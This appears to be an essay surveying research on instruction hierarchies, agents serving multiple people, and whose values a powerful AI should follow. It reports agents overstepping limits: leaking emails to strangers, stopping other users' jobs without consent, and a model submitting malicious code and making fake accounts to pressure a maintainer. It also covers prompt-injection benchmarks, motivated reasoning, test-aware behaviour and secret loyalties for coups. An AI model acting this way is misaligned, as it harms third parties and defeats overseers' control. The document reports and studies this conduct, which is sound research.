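If a shop's system message forbids its chatbot to recommend competitors and a customer asks it to recommend one, the chatbot should decline. In another kind of conflict, a user asks a model to summarise her emails, and one email contains an instruction to misreport a fact. The email has no authority, so the model should summarise it accurately.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 short scenarios, most of them conflicts like these. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of conflicts between the two, and resisted instructions hidden in a tool's output in 69.6% of conflicts. They passed about 97% of the scenarios without a conflict, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

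The averages hide very large differences between models. The last column of the table comes from a harder test with up to twelve ranks.

| Model | System over user | User over tool output | Up to twelve ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | Not tested |

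All five models have newer successors. The instructions also came from templates, whereas a determined attacker can keep trying until something works, so the models would probably score lower against one.

Models were much less likely to resist hidden instructions to spoil the user's answer than hidden instructions to harm other people. They resisted an instruction to misreport a tool's output only 45.4% of the time, but they resisted 94% of instructions to close other people's support tickets and 86.8% of instructions to disclose another ticket's details.

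Developers can improve the results by writing better rules. When the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about tool output raised Grok 4.20's score against hidden instructions from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B's score stayed at about 5%.

For some models, the rank of an instruction's source has little effect on whether they follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and the rest were unaffected by which channel an instruction came through. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually sided with the user, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. They did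 this with only four conflicts, all about style or format.

A model can also recognise that instructions conflict and still follow the wrong one. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-27B received five incompatible instructions about how to retrain a model, from an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a saved note and a tool. It listed all five, then followed the user's instruction, calling it "the most immediate and explicit". Under OpenAI's ranking, it should have followed the operator's policy. The language of the instructions may also matter. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests this with 78,894 cases in six languages.

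### Up to twelve ranks

A firm's directors, managers, departments and contractors may all give instructions to the same agent. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a longer ranking. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. If rule 3 asks for two-space indentation in a program and rule 7 asks for four, the model should use two.

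The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of 853 tasks. That score makes the models look worse than they are, because a model had to get every winning instruction right to pass a task. The programming tasks had six winning style rules on average, and a model that gets each rule right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all six 53% of the time. Still, people have little trouble comparing instructions to see which wins, and the researchers' checks suggest that a score of about 80% is achievable.

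Accuracy generally fell as the researchers added ranks and conflicts, even though the number of rules to satisfy stayed the same. In one version, a higher number meant higher priority. The researchers changed the numbers by up to three but kept their order, which left the correct answers unchanged. Even so, at least 8% of the programming tasks flipped between pass and fail for five of six models. GPT-5.4 did better on these tasks with more reasoning, rising from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at the high setting.

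Ordinary software can compare two numbers without error, but it can't easily identify which written instructions conflict, so the model still has to do some of this work. Written tags also create a security problem because, unlike the channels OpenAI relies on, they are part of the text. An attacker who can write text might give his own instruction the top rank. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger but leave it for later research and assume that someone trustworthy assigns the numbers.

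### Requests from people who don't own the agent

In these tests, each instruction at least comes with a rank. An agent with an email account also receives messages from people who have no rank, and its instructions may not cover how to treat them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own a group of agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. Some of these people had no connection to the lab, and the owner had never mentioned them. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their own configuration files.

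Helping a stranger is sometimes fine. A receptionist has what agency law would call implied authority to give visitors directions, and her employer would be annoyed if she refused. But no reasonable receptionist would think that authority covered handing over her employer's correspondence. The agents seem to have considered whether a request looked harmful but not whether the person had any right to make it, so a polite stranger could get almost anything if the request looked routine. Even harmless favours used computing time that the owner paid for. This is a case study, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

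### One agent each or one for everybody

When several people are all legitimate users, an agent's loyalty to one may harm the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios to compare a single agent serving everybody with a separate agent for each person. In most versions with separate agents, the agents could send each other messages.

In one scenario, four researchers shared an overnight budget of 100 million tokens, but their jobs needed 288 million, so some jobs had to be dropped. Across 25 scenarios of this type, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. Separate agents also did worse on average than the single agent in the other settings, which involved merging code before a deadline, booking urgent patients into a full clinic,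 and placing group orders.

Excessive loyalty to one user explains only part of this. Many agents never acted at all, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% when teams grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before receiving it. When a software check blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 45% when they were simply run again.

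Other agents did interfere with people they didn't serve. In the token scenarios, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value in total, though that may not have helped the researchers whose jobs were affected. Another AI model judged whether the researchers had consented, and nobody checked its labels against human judgements.

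These results support Kolt's objection that loyalty to a single user is too narrow a goal, but they don't show that everyone should share one agent. With Opus 5, clear instructions raised the separate clinic agents' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A shared agent also has to rank its users. The scoring in the token scenarios assumed that people told the truth about how urgent the work was, so the experiment can't show how a shared agent would treat someone who exaggerates.

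### A stranger in the way of a task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models. The models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had never given it an instruction, to accept the code. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

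Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that mistake caused the attack. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the code and replaced its history with a summary, as happens routinely in long tasks. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

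With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding an explicit prohibition under the heading "DO NOT ATTACK" was far more effective than adding correct information about the victim, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

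Of the seven models in this experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The other six often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Mythos 5 also gave worse reasons than the other models. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they lacked the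 training data to check. It resembles gerrymandering, since the model classified a real person as simulated and could then carry on. But the model also attacked when it classified the maintainer correctly, and many attacking runs contain no reasoning about harm, so a better definition of "real person" would not have been enough to prevent the attacks.

To find out how common this was, the researchers built 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party.

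| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
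| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for a model's behavior matter as much as its attack rate. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might do so where attacking is easier. Newer Claude models score much better, but they also suspect more often that someone is testing their alignment, so they may behave well only when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra is difficult to judge because it said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have known that there was nobody to hurt, but as Markovic (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, it was still breaking its instructions.

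All these exercises involved hacking with safeguards off, so they may not show much about how an AI travel agent would treat a hotel clerk. Still, they help explain why the models in *IH-Benchmark* protected other people's support tickets so well. Closing a stranger's ticket would not have helped those models finish the user's task, whereas attacking the maintainer seemed to be a way for Mythos 5 to finish its task.

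### Whose lives models say they prefer

Another method is to ask models to choose between people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a numerical scale to the choices. If a model is as likely to choose saving one person in one country as saving ten in another, the two outcomes get the same value on the scale. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at about ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium repeated the exercise with newer models in October 2025, most still valued groups unequally, but Grok 4 Fast valued them almost equally.

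The main weakness of this method is that it forces a choice. A person who values all lives equally but has to pick may lean slightly towards the poorer country every time, and the scale can turn this tiebreaker into a large difference in value. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed that models' answers to such surveys shift with small changes in format, including whether the survey allows an indifferent answer.

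*Speciesism in AI* (2025), by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, extends the questions to animals. Models chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. But when the researchers described an animal as more mentally capable than a particular human, the models tended to favour the animal. This preference is roughly the opposite of the New York majority's view in Happy's case, and it could disadvantage infants and people with dementia.

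The AISI experiments are another reason to be cautious about these surveys. Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway, so a model's stated preference between two groups may not predict how it treats either group while working.

### A false description from above

None of these experiments tested a model with a definition that its own principal had rigged, like the one that let a firm's travel agent bluff hotel clerks. In the travel agent's case, every instruction comes through the proper channel, so a model could score 100% on *IH-Benchmark* and still deceive the clerk.

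The closest evidence comes from an accident. Anthropic found four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had left it on the open internet. The partner's instructions implied that there was nobody real to harm, much as a rigged definition of who counts would. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic, too, found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated. But the partner had made an honest mistake, and a model that questioned every statement from its principals would be useless for legitimate exercises.

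A direct test would therefore need innocent definitions as well as rigged ones. Researchers could give the travel agent two specifications that leave out hotel clerks, one from a firm that forgot them and one from a firm that also rewards the agent for every discount. They could record whether the agent lies to the clerk, asks the firm what it meant, or tells anyone about the omission. They would need to watch the agent make real bookings over many steps, because a model that can explain what is wrong with the definition might still act on it.

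## Proposals for whose interests a powerful AI should serve

An AI travel agent may cheat a few hotel clerks if its firm badly defines whose interests it must protect. If an AI system became powerful enough to reshape the world, a bad definition could harm people everywhere. Several theorists have therefore proposed that such a system follow the combined values of society. Its designers would first have to decide who belongs to society, and they couldn't settle that by asking society, because they would already need to know whom to ask.

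### Who votes on who may vote

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Before a group can vote, someone has to decide who its members are. Deciding that by a vote raises the same question about who may take part in the earlier vote. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) uses the example of Northern Ireland. An old-style unionist would let the whole United Kingdom vote on the territory's future, while an Irish nationalist would call that boundary arbitrary, and both could be sincere democrats. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes.

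The economist Joseph Schumpeter would have let each people decide who belongs to it. Robert Dahl replied that, by this standard, Britain was a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, as Song (2012) recounts in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*.

Robert Goodin starts from the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arrhenius imagines Americans voting on where to test a nuclear weapon, either over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. They choose the border in a vote that is counted fairly but excludes everyone the test will hurt.

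Goodin would give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world. He rejects counting only the people a decision actually affects, because nobody would know who they were until after the vote. Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river, and farmers across the border would lose water if the dam were built. Under the rule Goodin rejects, the farmers should have had a vote only if the country decides to build the dam.

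The main objection to a worldwide electorate is its size. Song argues that democracy needs voters with fairly equal influence and enough trust to compromise, and that a worldwide electorate would have little of either. Limiting each vote to the people with a real stake would require a new electorate for every decision, and people would keep disputing who was affected. Song would keep the territorial state as the main boundary. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it cannot draw boundaries, which was the principle's purpose.

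Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging voting arrangements, not a procedure. Theorists still disagree about how much this helps. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) distinguish three versions of the boundary problem and argue that each can be solved, while *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that no single principle fits every case. A rival principle would give a vote to everyone subject to a law, but Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating it as part of the broader principle about affected interests.

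The objection about size is weaker when applied to a powerful AI. If a system could work out what billions of people want, those people wouldn't need to meet, study the issues or trust one another. Such a system might also affect everyone alive, so the usual disputes about who has a stake would largely disappear. But animals and future generations have interests too, and a principle based on affected interests gives no obvious reason to count only living people.

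### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what humanity would want under better conditions. The AI would begin with what each person wants, which may differ from what they ask for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

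The AI would then predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. For example, it would not count Fred's wish to kill Steve out of hatred if Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. It would also predict how people would influence one another as they matured together.

Next, the AI would look for where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, and act only there. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, gives the example of an AI that protects everyone from being killed by another machine but doesn't choose their pizza toppings. A strong wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so the process isn't a plain majority vote.

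Yudkowsky meant the result as a starting point, since humanity's agreed wishes could rewrite or replace the process. Before anyone set it irrevocably in motion, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

The proposal relies on extrapolation because the designers may be badly wrong about morality. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming their own values into a superintelligence, which would then have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. But nobody knows how to build such a process. Even "know more" is hard to specify, and Arbital advises against attempting it with the first advanced AI.

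### Why all living humans

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose idealised wishes the AI would work out. In both Yudkowsky's and Arbital's proposals, it consists of all living humans.

The most obvious alternative to including everyone is to include only the people who contributed to the project. Yudkowsky thinks programmers have no special claim to decide for everyone else. In his thought experiment, al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely want advice on avoiding a terrible mistake. They would never agree to include only Yudkowsky and his friends, but they might agree to include everyone. They would also advise him to include everyone, so he thinks he should. Including only contributors would also give everyone else a reason to fight the project.

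Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out animals. Including them might be a mistake that nobody could later undo, and if including them is right, people's extrapolated wishes will lead to that anyway. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be bizarre or cruel. Finally, people disagree about animals, so those who care most should use some of their own influence to protect them. On this view, animals could be protected without having a say.

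As Arbital acknowledges, the first two reasons would also justify excluding everyone except the project's contributors. The contributors could say that their own extrapolated wishes will lead them to include the rest of humanity if that is right, and that other people's wishes might contain something horrible. Arbital therefore relies on the third reason and adds that animals, unlike other people, can't support the project, agree to let it proceed or get angry about being left out.

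It gives similar reasons for excluding the dead and any intelligent aliens. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living can choose to include him later. Aliens aren't here to object either, and they might want things that humans would find appalling.

But Arbital also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who can't object. It points out that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that ignoring them seems unkind, and that their relatives might take offence. These are good reasons, but many animals will live in that future too, and some people would take offence on their behalf.

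Basing an AI's values only on those of living people would carry the effects of past killings into the AI's values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the world's population if colonisers had not killed so many of them.

Arbital's answer to most of these complaints is that the living can admit others later, as men in many countries did when they voted to give women the vote. But a majority could also remove people. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the process, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. The Fourteenth Amendment, by contrast, was written to prevent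 an ordinary majority from taking citizenship away.

Arbital suggests a safeguard in which the contributors' extrapolated wishes could approve or reject the outcome for humanity but not edit it. If they found it too horrible to allow, the AI would try again, leaving out any extrapolated wishes that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. A veto is much less dangerous than control, but this small group could still block a change that everyone else needed.

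### Five rival ways to count

Arbital also defends its choice of living humans as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The category is simple and includes everyone in today's politics.

A comment published beneath the article disputes this by listing five people who each favour a different rule:

- Alice would give equal weight to every living person.
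- Bob would give equal weight to every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations.

The commenter thinks none of these stands out enough to end the argument. If the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural rule would give each person enough influence to make fighting pointless. Equal weights would instead give researchers, investors and regulators a reason to fight, because they would lose most of their current influence, and they are among the people best able to stop the project.

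The commenter accepts that a superintelligence would create enough wealth to satisfy people who only want pleasant lives. But many people also care about how the rest of the world goes, and their wishes for it conflict however rich everyone becomes.

As the comment shows, Arbital's arguments are in tension. If animals and the dead don't count because they can't cause trouble, then people who can cause more trouble should count for more, which is close to Carol's rule. But if infants count because ignoring them would be unfair, the same concern for fairness may lead to Bob's rule. Alice's rule needs a separate reason, such as the equal worth of human beings, and people who reject that reason won't find her line obvious.

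Equal weighting has one practical advantage over Carol's rule. If an AI weighted people by influence, everyone would have a reason to gain as much influence as possible before the AI set the weights.

### Three decisions that designers cannot delegate

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that any attempt to have an AI follow society's values requires three decisions. The first is whose values count, which Baum calls "standing". The second is measurement, or how the AI finds out what those values are. The third is aggregation, or how it combines them.

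How an AI measures people's wishes can change what it does, even when everyone agrees on whom to count. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her behaviour would speed, but one that followed her view of how she ought to drive would save fuel. Extrapolating her wishes still requires someone to decide how far to extrapolate. Long reflection can also lead people to alarming conclusions, such as the philosopher David Benatar's view that people should stop having children, which would end humanity.

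Combining many people's preferences can also go wrong. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and a persistent minority taught it to be obscene. Counting each person once might have prevented that. Weighting preferences by how strongly people feel requires a way to compare one person's feelings with another's, and some people hold values they would not trade for anything.

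In one version of an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, representatives of different views negotiate, and if they fail to agree, the AI picks one of them at random to rule. Thomas Cederborg noticed how much power this gives to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that a good future is worth 1 and hell is worth minus 100. If talks fail, the other 99% face a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of hell, which has an expected value of minus 0.01. They would do better to accept a deal in which they give up almost everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out using a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation.

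Designers can't derive any of the three decisions from society's combined values, because those values don't exist until someone has made the decisions. Baum concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". Yudkowsky would answer that the AI can revise its starting rules, but the people counted at the start would decide on any revisions. He also accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting points might lead to different permanent results.

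### Ten contributors and ninety others

Suppose 100 people disagree about whether an AI should pursue X or Y. Of the 10 who built it, 8 favour X and 2 favour Y. Of the other 90, 30 favour X and 60 favour Y. Assume for simplicity that the AI follows the majority.

| What someone does | Decision affected | For X | For Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all 100 people once | Starting point | 38 | 62 |
| Counts only the contributors | Inclusion | 8 | 2 |
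| Also counts 50 copies of one X supporter | Inclusion | 88 | 62 |
| Kills 25 supporters of Y | Inclusion | 38 | 37 |
| Pressures 13 supporters of Y into switching | Measurement | 51 | 49 |
| Doubles the weight of X's supporters for feeling more strongly | Aggregation | 76 | 62 |

Y wins only in the first row. X's supporters could also gerrymander the 100 people into ten groups of ten and win six of the groups by 6 to 4.

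Coherent extrapolated volition might treat a 62–38 split as too little agreement and leave people to choose for themselves. That works for personal choices such as pizza toppings, but not for a question that needs one answer for everyone, such as whether the copies count.

Baum's 2024 paper classifies such manipulations by the decision they affect and by whether they change the AI's design or the world it measures. Designers can include only their allies, ask loaded questions or gerrymander. Once the design is fixed, other people can still kill their rivals or force them to assimilate. Baum imagines one country that builds an AI to follow the values of everyone alive, while another spends its money on weapons. The second country could then kill everyone in the first, and would have a motive to do so because the AI would follow the survivors' values.

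Copying a program is the least violent method in the table and may be the easiest, since anyone with enough hardware can do it. Twenty-five copies would have been enough for X to win. Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood would not necessarily prevent this, because a developer can count an AI's values without treating it as a legal person. The designer can leave the copies out if they have no claim to be counted, but if they do have one, Baum sees a dilemma between disenfranchising them and letting them outvote everyone else. He compares excluding them because of their numbers to apartheid in South Africa, where the white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

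Making all copies share one vote would restore Y's majority, but their owner could alter each copy slightly and call it an individual. A cyberattack could also change the values of thousands of identical copies at once, which Baum suggests might be a reason to exclude them. Another option is to announce a cut-off date in advance and not count copies made after it. The date would need a good independent reason, since Oklahoma's grandfather clause used a date to exclude Black voters without mentioning race.

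Baum defines manipulation as any action that alters society's combined values to suit the person acting, which includes benign acts such as campaigning for women's right to vote and teaching ethics. But he warns that designers could "select an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". The ten contributors might argue sincerely that strong feelings deserve more weight, or they might have tried several rules and kept the one that chose X, and an outsider would see the same rule either way.

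Yudkowsky also worried that programmers might try one procedure after another until they found one that suited them. He called this "gerrymandering" and would allow about three attempts. Such a limit only works if outsiders can see how many attempts the programmers made.

### Baum's remedies

Baum rejects doing nothing and suggests first agreeing on a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. One test is whether society's existing decisions, such as its laws, allow the action. A second is whether the action improves the rules on who counts and how. The third is whether the action is right under an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what society thinks.

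Killing shows why one test isn't enough. If only the living count, killing 25 supporters of Y breaks no rule about counting, because everyone still eligible is counted. Most countries' laws forbid it, but in a dictatorship the laws may not reflect what people want, and the killing would fail only the third test.

Designers could also have the AI pursue a goal other than following society's values, such as the happiness of all beings that can feel. Nobody could change that goal by winning over voters. But designers would still have to decide whose happiness counts, and someone could shift the total by creating beings with an enormous capacity for happiness.

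Baum is more hopeful about a hybrid, in which an AI follows society's wishes unless they would seriously reduce overall welfare. This would protect a minority from a cruel majority in some of Yudkowsky's worst cases. But the designers would have to decide how large a reduction counts as serious, which is the kind of power Yudkowsky did not want them to have.

Recent work on legal alignment, including the 2026 paper that considers training AI systems in legal reasoning, resembles Baum's first test. Many people have already argued over the law, so a developer who relies on it doesn't have to invent a standard alone. But the developer also adopts the law's limits on who counts. An AI that followed American law on who may seek habeas corpus would exclude elephants, and national laws seldom give foreigners a vote on decisions that harm them.

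### Stopping a small group from taking over

A group that controlled a powerful AI might simply order it to obey the group rather than rig a count. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that people seizing power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom AI systems could replace. They also warn that someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that many other people later rely on. They recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems among several parties. The rules would bind even the heads of companies and governments.

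Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 forbids its Claude models from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. The rule resembles a corporate lawyer's duty to the company, which lets her resist a director who is acting against the company's interests.

Such rules don't require anyone to settle whose values an AI should follow. Alice, Bob and Evelyn disagree about whom to count, but all three could agree that ten contributors should not rule the other ninety. Carol might want an exception for people who already have power. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for humanity's extrapolated wishes to forbid something than to demand it, but for a different reason. He was more willing to trust a warning from people's wiser future selves than an instruction that people today couldn't understand.

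The hard cases depend on what counts as "illegitimate". Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A secret plot would fail these tests, but it is less clear whether an elected government would fail them if it used AI to weaken its courts through lawful votes. Anyone who can retrain the model can also remove the rule, so outsiders would need enough access to test the model and inspect how the company trained it.
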